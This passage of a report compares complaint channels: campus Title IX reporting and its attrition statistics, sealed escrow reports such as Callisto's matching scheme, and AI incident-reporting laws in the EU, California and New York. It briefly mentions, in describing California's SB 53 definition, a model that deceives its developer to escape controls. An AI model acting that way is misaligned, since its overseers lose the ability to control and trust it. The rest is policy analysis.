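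There is a serious case for compelled disclosure. According to the abstract reproduced in the University of Oregon's *On the psychology of required reporting*, supporters argue that universities can investigate and remedy more assaults if they hear about more of them. Many of the people Holland and colleagues surveyed also wanted to punish perpetrators and protect other students. If one man assaults several people, the first survivor's silence leaves the next at risk, so others also have a stake in her decision. A strict rule would also make it harder for a head of department to bury a complaint against a colleague.

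The case for universal mandatory reporting depends on it producing more reports, and there is little evidence that it does. In an experiment by Sears-Greer and Meston (2024), described by Holland and colleagues, students considering an imaginary university said they would be less likely to report some assaults if every employee had to pass reports on than if every employee kept them confidential. Richards and colleagues (2023), in a paper on Holland's publication list, *Title IX Work*, found null effects of universal mandatory reporting in a statewide college sample, which makes a large effect in either direction less likely. Letting students decide does not solve the problem either, since the campus where 3.9% of survivors went to the Title IX office had a student-directed policy.

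In a survey of 1,045 people by Holland and colleagues, 61% preferred a policy under which staff report only with the survivor's consent over one that compels disclosure. Among students the figure was 68%, while other adults split almost evenly. Supporters of the consent policy trusted universities slightly less, averaging 3.47 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.58 among supporters of compelled disclosure.

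Where such rules apply, a student has to find out who can keep her disclosure confidential before she says anything. *How is a Student to Know Who They Can Talk To?*, by Eno, Armstrong and colleagues, is about university websites, where students often have to look for this information. People who complain to technology companies face similar uncertainty. The woman Discord banned after she made a report could not have known that her own account was at risk.

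No channel can investigate a complaint and also promise complete confidentiality, because the respondent needs to know the accusation to answer it. But a channel can let people ask for advice without filing a complaint. It can also tell them, before they type anything, who will read the message and when those readers would have to pass it on.

### Reports that stay sealed until a second person comes forward

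Holland, Cortina and Freyd proposed several alternatives to compelled disclosure. One, described in Medical Xpress' *Reasoning behind campus sexual assault policies challenged by psychologists* (2018), was a time-stamped electronic record that would be submitted automatically if another student named the same perpetrator. Lawyers call this an information escrow, after the arrangement in which a third party holds money until a buyer and a seller have both met their conditions.

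*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) gives the fullest account of the idea. It starts from a first-mover problem. The first person to accuse a harasser risks retaliation and has only her word against his, while the second has support. If every victim waits for someone else to go first, nobody reports. With an escrow, a victim files a sealed report, and the escrow holder keeps it secret until a second report names the same person, then releases both together. Neither victim knew whether she was first, so it is also harder to dismiss the second as a copycat.

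Suppose a professor has harassed two students, and each has a 10% chance of complaining openly. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Now add an escrow. Ayres and Unkovic assume that it attracts 5% of the students who would have complained openly and 15% of those who would have stayed silent. Each student then has a 9.5% chance of complaining openly and a 14% chance of filing a sealed report. An investigation begins if at least one complains openly or if both file sealed reports:

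(1 − 0.905²) + 0.14² = 18.1% + 2.0% = 20.1%

The gain grows with the number of victims, and a lone victim is worse off.

| Victims of the same person | Chance of an investigation without escrow | With escrow | Sealed reports that never find a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 86% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 74% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 64% |

In Ayres and Unkovic's model, an escrow raises the chance of an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2% across the assumed mix of harassers. About 74% of sealed reports are never matched, and this rises to 97.1% if release requires three reports instead of two. The inputs are guesses they collected by informally asking professors and students, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. When they raised the chance of an open complaint to 70%, the escrow slightly reduced the chance of an investigation,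 from 94.6% to 93.8%. An escrow is worth having where most victims stay silent and most offenders reoffend.

### How Callisto locks a report

An escrow holder who can read the reports might leak them, and a court could order their release. Callisto, an American non-profit that began by running a reporting site for universities, designed a later version so that its staff could not read what users wrote. Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *Callisto*. The user enters something that identifies the accused person, such as a phone number or the address of a social media page. Her computer and a key server turn this into a long, random-looking number, without the server learning whom she named. Anyone who names the same person gets the same number.

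Her computer uses the number to define a straight line, y = ax + k, where k is the secret needed to unlock the report. It then sends Callisto the locked report and one point on that line. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so Callisto learns nothing about k from it. A second user who names the same person supplies a different point on the same line, and two points are enough to determine the line, and therefore k.

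If the line is y = 3x + 7, the secret is 7. One survivor's point is (2, 13) and another's is (5, 22). Together they give a slope of (22 − 13) ÷ (5 − 2) = 3 and a secret of 13 − (3 × 2) = 7. Callisto does the same calculation with numbers up to 78 digits long. If one user files twice about the same person, her computer produces the same point again, so she can't unlock anything alone. The points are also encrypted so that only a lawyer approved by Callisto can use them. After a match, each user gets a lawyer, who explains her options and can put the survivors in touch with each other if appropriate.

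### Where an escrow can fail

The method depends on two people identifying the same man in the same way. Rajan and colleagues insisted on identifiers such as email addresses because they are relatively unambiguous, which lowers the risk of matching reports about different people. But the method can then miss real matches, since one survivor may know only the man's phone number and another only his Instagram page.

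A guilty man could also exploit the matching by filing a false report against himself to find out whether a real one exists, as Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018) point out in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*. If two reports are enough for a match, his fake would reveal a real one, and he may then guess who filed it. They propose tying every report to a verified identity, which the authorities learn after a match. Rajan and colleagues object that whoever registers the users would then know who was likely to be using the service. They prefer to admit people by invitation and let lawyers judge suspicious matches. *Cryptography for #MeToo* proposes a design that protects the identities of both the accuser and the accused and makes false accusations traceable.

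The two teams also disagree about how many reports to require. Arun and colleagues let each user choose, because two accusers may be enough against a fellow student but not against a politician. Callisto fixed the number at two, reasoning that a distressed person has no good basis for choosing. Callisto's rule seems better for campus assault, because few reports would be matched if three were required.

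Delay hurts both sides. The harasser may go on harassing people while a report is on hold. An innocent respondent may learn of an accusation years later, when he can no longer work out where he was but the complainant has a record made at the time. Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge this imbalance but don't resolve it.

### What became of Callisto

Arun and colleagues cite Callisto's own early figures from 13 universities, where survivors who visited the site were five times as likely to report as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to 4. The fivefold difference probably overstates the site's effect, because people who are already thinking of reporting are more likely to visit.

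The New York Health Foundation, which funded a pilot, gives more modest numbers for 2018–19. The site had 3,528 visitors, who created 280 records. They entered 87 of these into matching, and more than 30 cases went directly to Title IX coordinators. Most of the records stayed private, which isn't necessarily a failure. A dated record may be all that some survivors want, and over 40% of surveyed users had used the site to learn about their reporting options.

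The pilot also had difficulties with the institutions it was meant to serve. Contract delays ruled out the three colleges originally planned. Some universities left the decision to adopt the system to the Title IX office, which caused tension and weakened its use, and some administrators saw little point in matching when perpetrators might come from outside the campus. Callisto then redesigned the service so that matches went to a lawyer instead of the university. In 2022 it launched Callisto Vault, which survivors can use without their university's involvement. It is open to anyone in the United States with an active university email address.

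Callisto was independent of universities, but its funding was not secure. In September 2024 Callisto (2024) announced that it needed $1 million to avoid closing. It stopped creating new accounts and warned that it might have to delete users' data, after giving them time to download their records. Less than two months later, Callisto said donations had saved it and accounts and matching were working again. A sealed report may have to wait years for a match, so whoever holds it needs funding for that long.

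### What an AI channel could change

Design can reduce the effort of filing a complaint. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a pilot of a chatbot for survivors of image-based sexual abuse. The chatbot collects the facts, summarises them for confirmation and drafts a formal report. The survivor adds her personal details and submits the report herself, so she keeps control of it. In one sample about pictures shared on WhatsApp, the draft gave the location of the incident as "Unknown, assumed to involve the ex-partner", which puts a suspicion about a person in a field meant for a place. A distressed user could easily miss such a mistake, and the respondent could later use it against her.

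The design of a complaint channel might also help people who think their experience is too minor to report. *Recommended Actions for the American Astronomical Society* (2025), written by a committee of the society, proposes an escrow for small but persistent acts of harassment at its meetings. Ideally, a trained staff member would then talk to the person responsible. In the committee's survey, 69% of respondents expected an escrow to be somewhat or very effective, though they had not tried one. An AI company could collect minor complaints about a product in the same way and act when they form a pattern, without asking each user to show that their case was serious.

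A full escrow suits some AI harms much better than others. The victim of a sexual deepfake needs to send a takedown request at once, because the image can spread while a sealed report waits. She could also file a sealed report, which might expose someone who targets several classmates, but only if she has some idea who made the image.

People whom an automated system has turned down for a job or a flat are rarely the only ones harmed, since the same software assesses many others, but fear of complaining first is probably not what stops them. An escrow that held complaints until others made similar ones would have been useless to the applicants iTutorGroup turned down unless they suspected the software. Telling people that an algorithm made the decision would help them more. Employees of AI companies are closer to the people Ayres and Unkovic had in mind, because they have reason to fear retaliation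 and several colleagues may know of the same danger. Arun and colleagues suggest that people accusing an employer might want 50 others to join them, a number that a small safety team could not reach.

A company can do little about shame and self-blame except avoid making them worse. It can improve its reputation, but if it has ignored complaints for years, it should expect few reports for some time after it fixes the channel.

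## What happened to complaints in the Title IX records

The few students who report sexual misconduct use a procedure that earlier students had to press for. In the 1970s, women at Yale collected accounts of sexual harassment by faculty and asked administrators for a formal way to complain. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon helped extend Title IX to sexual harassment through a lawsuit against the university (Reynolds, Armstrong and Levitsky, 2023). Until recently, hardly anyone counted the outcomes of such complaints.

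A report goes to the university's Title IX coordinator. If it leads to a formal process, investigators gather evidence and a hearing officer or panel decides whether the respondent is "responsible", which usually means more likely than not to have broken the university's rules. If so, the university chooses a sanction. A case can end at any of these points.

### From report to sanction

In 2019, the criminologist Tara Richards published the first statewide count, covering 1,054 incidents reported to Title IX coordinators at 42 institutions in one Mid-Atlantic state during the 2015 academic year. Her main conclusion, according to *No Evidence of Weaponized Title IX at Institutions of Higher Education*, a Palo Alto University summary with long extracts, was that reports mostly led to services for victims and seldom to punishment.

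According to Richards, Claxton and Gillespie (2021), in *Examining Incidents of Sexual Misconduct Reported to Title IX Coordinators*, nearly 76% of the incidents never went through the formal process. Fewer than half of those that did ended in a finding of responsibility. Of those findings, 28.57% led to a suspension and 18.49% to an expulsion.

Those last two percentages are precise enough to recover the case counts. About 255 incidents went through the process, so there were fewer than 128 findings of responsibility. The only total below 128 that produces both percentages is 119, with 34 suspensions (34 ÷ 119 = 28.57%) and 22 expulsions (22 ÷ 119 = 18.49%). So universities removed a student in at most 56 cases, or 5.3 per 100 reports. The true figure is lower if they suspended some students before expelling them.

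New York's "Enough is Enough" law has required universities to send the state similar counts since 2018. Richards and colleagues analysed the first set, which covered 3,829 incidents at 209 institutions. The share of reports that reached each stage was very similar to the share in the counts above.

| Stage | Mid-Atlantic cases | Per 100 reports | New York cases | Per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
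| Reported to the coordinator | 1,054 | 100 | 3,829 | 100 |
| Complainant or university sought the formal process | not given | – | 870 | 22.7 |
| Went through the formal process | about 255 | 24 | 769 | 20.1 |
| Respondent found responsible | 119 | 11.3 | 412 | 10.8 |
| Respondent suspended or expelled (at most) | 56 | 5.3 | 237 | 6.2 |

Most of the attrition happens before anyone investigates. Of the New York reports that did not end in a removal, 82% never entered the formal process. If New York's universities had found the respondent responsible in every case they decided, and had removed the same share of those found responsible, removals would have risen from 6.2 to about 10.4 per 100 reports. Doubling the share of reports that entered the formal process, with everything afterwards unchanged, would have raised removals to 12.4 per 100.

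The New York figures for the intermediate stages need some caution because they don't add up. Universities recorded 237 cases as withdrawn or informally resolved (by coincidence, the same number as the removals) and 691 as ending in a finding, a total of 928, but only 769 cases went through the process. Some institutions may have included cases from earlier years or counted a case twice. An error of this size could change the intermediate rates considerably, but not the fact that most reports went no further.

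Outcomes also differed by type of institution, which the state totals don't show. Public four-year universities removed a student in up to 8.1 cases per 100 reports, community colleges in 6.7 and independent institutions in 4.8. At independent institutions, complainants withdrew or the parties settled informally in 39% of processed cases, compared with 18% at public universities. They also found a smaller share of respondents responsible. Perhaps their students preferred private settlements, or perhaps staff encouraged them, but the counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

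### What later figures add

In Massachusetts, reports of campus sexual misconduct rose from 2,751 in 2023 to 3,117 in 2024, while the number of people found responsible fell from 123 to 90 (Massachusetts Department of Higher Education, 2026, *Annual Report on Campus Sexual Misconduct Incident Data*). The rate fell from 4.5 people found responsible per 100 reports to 2.9. In 2024, only 70 of the 90 people found responsible received any disciplinary action.

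The difference between these rates and New York's 10.8 doesn't show that universities have become more lenient, because Massachusetts counts sexual harassment, which New York's definition leaves out, and includes reports against employees. Almost a third of the 2024 reports also named no known respondent, so a university could hardly hold anyone responsible. Leaving those reports out raises the 2024 rate to 4.2. A university may also decide a case the year after it receives the report, so a fall between two adjacent years is weak evidence of a trend.

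USA TODAY asked large public universities for the number of reports, investigations, findings and sanctions involving accused students from 2014 to 2020. The Fierberg National Law Group's *How Many Students Did Your University Suspend or Expel for Sexual Misconduct* reproduces the questions. Records from 56 universities showed 1,094 suspensions and 594 expulsions. If every university supplied all seven years, that comes to about three suspensions and one or two expulsions per university per year. These figures make mass expulsion implausible, but they don't show what share of complaints succeeded. Calculating that share would also require a count of reports, and universities differ in what they record as a report.

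Campus crime statistics leave out many cases that appear in Title IX records. Richards (2019), in *Campus Sexual Harassment*, found that universities' annual security reports captured only about half the sexual assaults reported to Title IX coordinators, and about a third of other misconduct such as stalking. The security reports cover fewer places and offences. Richards and Gillespie found that coordinators at most New York institutions had received more reports than the public figures showed.

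### Why a complaint goes no further

The University of Maryland's *2024-25 Sexual Harassment and Other Sexual Misconduct Report* is unusually helpful because it gives an outcome for each of the 278 reports the Title IX office received. The office emailed every complainant it could identify and offered a meeting.

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complainant did not answer | 85 | 31% |
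| Complainant wanted only supportive measures | 60 | 22% |
| Complainant declined to meet | 52 | 19% |
| University had no authority over the respondent | 28 | 10% |
| Formal complaint | 23 | 8% |
| Another office was responsible | 21 | 8% |
| Office could not identify the complainant | 9 | 3% |

Eight percent of reports became formal complaints. But nearly half of all reports concerned someone who never met with the office, and many of these people may not have chosen to report. Maryland requires teaching staff, supervisors, coaches and resident assistants to pass on disclosures to the office. So a student who ignores an unexpected email from the office may only have confided in a lecturer, and should not be counted as having abandoned a complaint.

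The share of complainants who filed a formal complaint therefore depends heavily on the denominator. If we count only complainants who engaged with the office and whose cases it could act on, 23 filed and 60 wanted supportive measures, so the share is 28% rather than 8%. Both figures are correct, but a university that wanted to look effective would quote 28%, while a critic would quote 8%.

Complainants who filed had a real chance of success. By the time Maryland published its report, it had decided 14 of the 23 cases and found the respondent responsible for at least some of the conduct in nine. It had dismissed six others, and three were pending. In six of the nine, the respondent had to leave, at least for a time. Two were expelled, one was suspended for a year, and the other three lost a job or were barred from the campus. That is 2.2 removals per 100 reports, or 3.2 if all three pending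 cases also end in removal.

#### Weak contact and missing records

The California State Auditor (2026) reviewed 97 cases at California State University campuses, including some that Title IX offices had closed without formal action. Staff often emailed complainants to ask whether they wanted to go ahead. When a complainant didn't reply, staff did not always record whether they had considered contacting them another way, such as by phone. An unanswered email can mean that the complainant isn't interested or that the university gave up too easily.

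In one case, campus officials told the auditors that a staff member might have met the complainant without documenting it. The auditors could not tell whether the office had responded appropriately to her allegations, and nobody inside the university could have checked either. A case like this counts as closed in the statistics, as do cases where the complainant asked the office to stop pursuing the complaint.

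Even so, the California State Auditor found substantive problems in only six of the 97 cases and room for improvement in the handling of 19. The auditors chose cases from different phases of the procedure, so these proportions may not hold for the system as a whole, but they suggest that outright mishandling explains only part of the attrition.

An earlier, harsher audit examined 40 cases against employees from 2016 to 2022, at the system's central office and three campuses. Nearly a dozen had closed without thorough explanation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In another case, a contractor reported that a faculty member had hugged her, touched her hair and kissed a colleague of hers without consent. The California State Auditor (2023) notes that the campus accepted that this had happened but decided it did not meet the definition of sexual harassment. In a table of outcomes,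 her complaint would look the same as one that nobody could substantiate.

#### Delay and thin staffing

Complainants who persist can wait a long time. Vanderbilt University is relatively quick, but its *Title IX Annual Data Report* shows that investigations in 2023–24 took an average of 83 days, and that cases that went to a hearing took another 90 days from the investigators' final report to the end of any appeal. Michigan State University has had an average of 361 days, about a quarter of a four-year undergraduate degree. The two universities' figures are not strictly comparable because universities measure from different start and end points.

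Staff turnover can make the wait longer. CalMatters, a non-profit news site, followed a Sonoma State student called Amanda, who went to the campus police in February 2022 about an assault the previous October. In July 2023, 17 months after she went to the police, the hearing officer issued a finding that a fellow student had raped her. Between 2021 and 2024, seven people left the five positions in Sonoma State's Title IX office and were replaced. Each new investigator has to learn the file, and the complainant may have to explain again what happened to her.

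Amanda's case would appear in the records as a success. A complainant who gave up after a year of changing investigators would appear as a withdrawal, and a reader couldn't tell that she left because of the delay.

#### What an observer saw inside the office

The sociologist Nicole Bedera spent 2018–19 observing the Title IX office of an unnamed large public university and conducted 76 interviews with its administrators and students. Her book, *On the Wrong Side*, describes how administrators reached their decisions, which tables of outcomes don't show. According to a summary in the online magazine Jezebel, administrators tended to regard women's trauma either as too severe for the university to remedy or as hysteria. Sometimes they concluded that both students were telling the truth as they saw it, but gave the man's belief in his innocence more weight than the woman's account of being violated.

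A complainant who is told that the university can do little for her may well settle for a no-contact order, and the office will record that she wanted only supportive measures. This is the best reason to doubt that such entries always reflect a free choice. But the evidence comes from one office and depends partly on how Bedera interpreted what she saw. Administrators elsewhere may behave differently, and the rules have changed since.

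Bedera told an interviewer for Spitfire News' *Title IX was 'Trump's canary in the coal mine'* that every survivor in her research and in similar studies said their education had suffered. *Inconsistency is the Consistency* (2022), a smaller study, points in the same direction. It drew on interviews with 11 student survivors who had used the process at four public universities in Maryland, and sets their accounts alongside other research in which students who report often describe negative experiences. Interviews like these are good for learning how a procedure hurts people, but they can't show how many it hurts. An assault can also damage someone's education even if the university handles the complaint perfectly.

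#### Retaliation

Some complainants face pressure from the respondent or the university. For *The Cost of Reporting* (2021), the survivor-led advocacy group Know Your IX surveyed more than 100 students who had reported sexual violence to their schools. About 39% described a serious disruption to their education, such as taking leave, transferring or dropping out, and 15% said their school had punished them or threatened to. The students chose whether to take part, and those with the worst experiences had the most reason to respond. The survey is evidence that retaliation happens, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to everyone who reports.

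Official counts, by contrast, probably understate retaliation, because a student who withdraws a complaint out of fear is unlikely to file a second one about that fear. Only one of Maryland's 23 formal complaints included an allegation of retaliation, which the university upheld.

### Complainants who do not want a hearing

The figures can be read more favourably. A student may need to stop sharing a building with the respondent, or to postpone an exam, without wanting months of investigation. Universities can arrange both without deciding who is telling the truth. In New York, complainants sought no-contact orders in 24% of incidents, slightly more often than they sought the formal process. Richards and colleagues found that when complainants did seek that process, universities went ahead in 88% of cases, so outright refusal was uncommon.

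If most complainants wanted this kind of help and got it, low attrition would be the wrong goal. A university could double its hearings by pushing reluctant students into them, and serve those students worse. Even complainants who go through with a hearing may not want the heaviest penalty. A University of Maryland official told The Diamondback, the university's student newspaper, that some ask for a suspension with educational sanctions.

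The large number of referrals to counselling and other services, which universities often cite as evidence that people got help, is weaker evidence than it looks. New York universities use the State Education Department's form, *Article 129-B "Enough is Enough"*, to report how many complainants requested a referral. According to Washington Square News (2020), a student newspaper, all 173 complainants at New York University in 2018 were reported as requesting one. It seems unlikely that all of them asked, and the university may have counted everyone to whom it offered services.

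The same doubt applies to Maryland, which made exactly 278 referrals to counselling or health services in a year with 278 reports. Its first email to complainants lists such resources, so a referral may be little more than that list. The rarer measures are better evidence of individual help. Maryland issued 32 no-contact orders, made 16 academic adjustments and moved three people to different housing, though some of these measures were for respondents.

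### What respondents have objected to

A low removal rate would also be appropriate if many of the accused had not broken the rules, and universities can remove too many people as well as too few. An expulsion can end a student's education and affect their later applications. New York requires universities to mark some findings on a student's transcript. In 2014 and 2015, dozens of law professors at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania signed open letters arguing that their universities' procedures lacked basic protections for the accused. Richards and colleagues cite a count of more than 500 lawsuits by accused students between 2011 and 2019.

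Some of those students won. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled for a student in *Doe v. Baum*, a case against the University of Michigan. The University of Michigan (2022) explains that public universities in the court's region must hold a live hearing if the case turns on whom to believe and the student could face suspension or expulsion. The hearing must let the respondent, or someone acting for them, question the complainant directly. The reasoning is that when two people give incompatible accounts of what happened in private, a decision-maker who has only read an investigator's summary has little basis for choosing between them.

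The 2020 federal regulations extended live hearings and cross-examination to universities across the country. Critics predicted that fewer victims would come forward, because a complainant now had to expect the respondent's adviser to question her about the harassment or assault she reported. Hearings may make findings more accurate while reducing the number of cases that reach a finding. A university that measured only the accuracy of its decisions would miss any drop in cases.

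In New York's 2018 figures, universities cleared the respondent in 40% of the cases they decided, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the process convicts everyone accused. The rate also suggests, as Richards and colleagues say, that universities did not pursue only the easy cases. But it doesn't show whether they cleared the right respondents. Finding that out would take an independent review of a sample of case files, which can't be done from the totals that universities send to the state.

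### What the counts cannot explain

Attrition figures show where complaints drop out of the process, but not why. When a case ends with an unanswered email, the student may never have wanted to report, or she may have feared retaliation, distrusted the university, or already got what she needed from a friend. The right response depends on the reason, and for some of these students it is to leave them alone.

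State totals make this worse because they do not track individual cases. New York publishes how many complainants sought a no-contact order and how many sought the formal process, but not how many did both or neither. The totals also don't show whether people who withdrew had waited longer than the others. A university could answer most of these questions by recording who made the report, how staff tried to reach the complainant, what she asked for, and whether she got it. Someone outside the Title IX office would need to ask complainants why they withdrew, since few people will tell an office directly that they don't trust it.

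The rate of about five or six removals per 100 reports should not be applied to AI, because removing a student is a punishment, whereas someone harmed by an AI system usually wants a correction, a deletion or a new decision. Closed cases, however, are ambiguous in both settings. OpenAI's support desk replied to Allan Brooks several times without addressing the psychological harm he was reporting, and a company that tracked only whether staff had answered would count such an exchange as handled. Companies need to record people who got what they asked for separately from people who stopped writing.

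### Complaining about the university to the federal government

A student who thinks her university mishandled a complaint can take it to the Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Education. Respondents can use it too. Filing is free and doesn't require a lawyer, but the office normally expects a complaint within 180 days of the university's alleged discrimination, though it can waive the limit. The office decides whether to open an investigation. It examines whether the university met its duties under Title IX and doesn't hold a new hearing on whether the assault happened. It usually settles a case through an agreement in which the university promises changes. In principle, the government can withdraw federal funding from a university that refuses.

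Investigations by the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) can go well beyond the original complaint. At Michigan State, investigators visited the campus and invited people to talk confidentially, and other students and employees, including survivors, contacted them afterwards. *OCR Letter to Michigan State Closing Investigation* records, among other failings, that the university had not properly told students and employees who its Title IX coordinator was. A student who doesn't know whom to contact can't use the channel, and someone reviewing only the cases that reached the coordinator would miss this problem.

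The office can also uncover a pattern. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Department of Education OCR Title IX Investigation of Frostburg State University* describes an inquiry that began with two complainants and found that the Maryland university had mishandled a number of other reports between 2010 and 2014. In September 2016, the university agreed to make changes. By then, many of the students who had made those reports had probably left, so the agreement stood to help later students more than it helped them.

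*The Role of Title IX Coordinators on College and University Campuses* notes that the government's list of colleges under investigation for mishandling sexual violence started with 55 campuses in 2014. By 2018 there were 337 active investigations at 242 colleges. In the 2024 financial year, the Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights received 22,687 complaints about discrimination of all kinds, a record by its own count. The following March, the department announced that it would cut about half its workforce, and it closed seven of the office's twelve regional branches. Lawsuits over the cuts followed. With that many complaints and fewer staff, the office will have to investigate fewer of them or take longer.

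In 2025 the department told universities to return to the 2020 regulations, which require live hearings and give accused students stronger protections. According to Rhode Island PBS's *US Colleges Returning to Campus Sexual Assault Rules*, this applied even to investigations that had begun under the Biden administration's rules, so the procedure changed midway for some students. The 2020 regulations require a university to contact the complainant promptly, offer supportive measures and follow a set grievance process. Beyond those duties, its response must not be "deliberately indifferent", meaning clearly unreasonable given what it knew, which is hard for a complainant to prove. If an office sent one email offering support and explaining how to file, then closed the case after getting no reply, it could argue that it had done what the rules require.

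The office's stated priorities are now elsewhere. The U.S. Department of Education's (2026) account of the office's work in June 2026 begins with action against a Colorado school district over transgender students' access to girls' sports and changing rooms. The department announced further cases about sports participation in *Office for Civil Rights Initiates 18 Title IX Investigations*. These announcements don't prove that complaints about sexual assault go unread, because press releases show what an agency wants to publicise and most of its casework is routine. But a student deciding whether to file has little other information, and she may reasonably expect a long wait.

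## Reporting AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system harms someone or comes close to it. Governments and researchers collect reports of incidents mainly to prevent future ones. The US Office for Civil Rights decides whether to investigate each complaint it receives, but most systems for reporting AI incidents have no such step. When someone who has already been harmed files a report, the people who receive it have neither the power nor the duty to answer it.

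| System | Who files | Who reads the report | What the harmed person hears | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Company that provides a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | Nothing required | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a very powerful general-purpose model | The European Commission's AI Office | Nothing required | In force |
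| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | National market surveillance authority | No guaranteed decision | In force, for rules that already apply |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers, who must, and the public, who may | State Office of Emergency Services | Nothing required | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | New office in the state's financial regulator | Nothing required | Starts 1 January 2027 |
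| AI Incident Database | Anyone who can point to a public account | Volunteer and staff editors | A public entry, if accepted | Voluntary |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, since software gathers news stories | OECD staff and the public | Nothing | Voluntary |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Anyone | The commission and other law enforcers | General advice | In force |

### What companies must report in the EU

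Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or sell them under their own name, to report serious incidents. They report to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted infrastructure. The authority then has 7 days to take appropriate measures.

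In September 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance and a reporting template (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). According to AI CERTs, a certification company, the template covers the system's identity, a timeline, the severity of the outcome and the provider's response. The organisation using the system reports the incident if the provider does not. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the injured person that a report exists.

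It is unclear whether Article 73 applies yet. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the obligations for systems used in areas such as hiring and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a date of August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those obligations, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework" for such systems. A provider could reasonably argue that it does not have to report incidents until December 2027.

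Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply since August 2026. This duty covers a company like OpenAI, but not a small firm that sells hiring software.

### The right to complain to an authority

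Article 85 is the part of the Act closest to a redress channel. Anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no special interest or legal standing, so a neighbour, a charity or a competitor could file. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the authority can access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. An authority with these powers might have helped the teachers in Houston who could not see inside the algorithm that rated them.

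The weakness is that authorities owe complainants little. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* requires authorities to take complaints "into account" in their surveillance work and handle them under their own procedures, but it doesn't require them to decide the case or order a remedy for the complainant. EU data protection law requires much more of authorities. A data protection authority must tell the complainant about the progress and outcome of a complaint, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court.

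The European Commission's *Recital 170*, which reproduces the explanatory text behind the article, gives the drafters' reason for the difference. It states that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems affect. On that view, the complaint only needs to alert the authority, because courts, equality bodies and data protection authorities will deal with the injury. This looks optimistic given the cases Pi and Proctor collected, in which people often could not discover or prove what an algorithm had done to them.

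The Omnibus also limits what people can complain about for now. In December 2026 a complainant can allege a breach of the Act's transparency rules or its bans. Since 2 December the bans have covered AI systems that make intimate images of people without consent. But an applicant rejected by hiring software can't yet complain that the provider broke the rules for high-risk systems. Until those rules apply, she would do better to use data protection or discrimination law.

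### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, which are models trained with a very large amount of computing. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A report includes the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

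The definition is narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes catastrophe materially more likely. Mary Louis could not have used this system, because the tool that scored her as a tenant isn't a frontier model. Allan Brooks would also have struggled to use it, since his injury was a delusion that disrupted his life for a few weeks.

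Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but the office must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a person who files one can't use a records request to see what the company told the office about the same event. The exemption may encourage companies to write more frankly, because rivals and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read their reports. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary with names removed. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports it has received or acted on.

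New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give large developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. SB 53 and the AI Act also protect some staff who disclose dangers, through procedures separate from incident reporting.

#### A test case from self-driving cars

General reporting duties for AI companies are too new to have a record, but the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. In October 2023 a driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging, which the car's cameras had recorded. The omission came out within weeks. Cruise recalled its software and in 2024 agreed to pay a $1.5 million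 civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine.

The Cruise case shows that mandatory reporting can lead to a fix and a penalty even when the company's report is misleading, provided someone else has the evidence. Here, the evidence was a video of a public street. With a chatbot, only the company and the user have a full record of their conversations, so nobody else would notice an omission from the company's report unless the user complained. Both fines went to the government, and the injured woman had to reach her own settlement with Cruise.

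### Databases and consumer complaints

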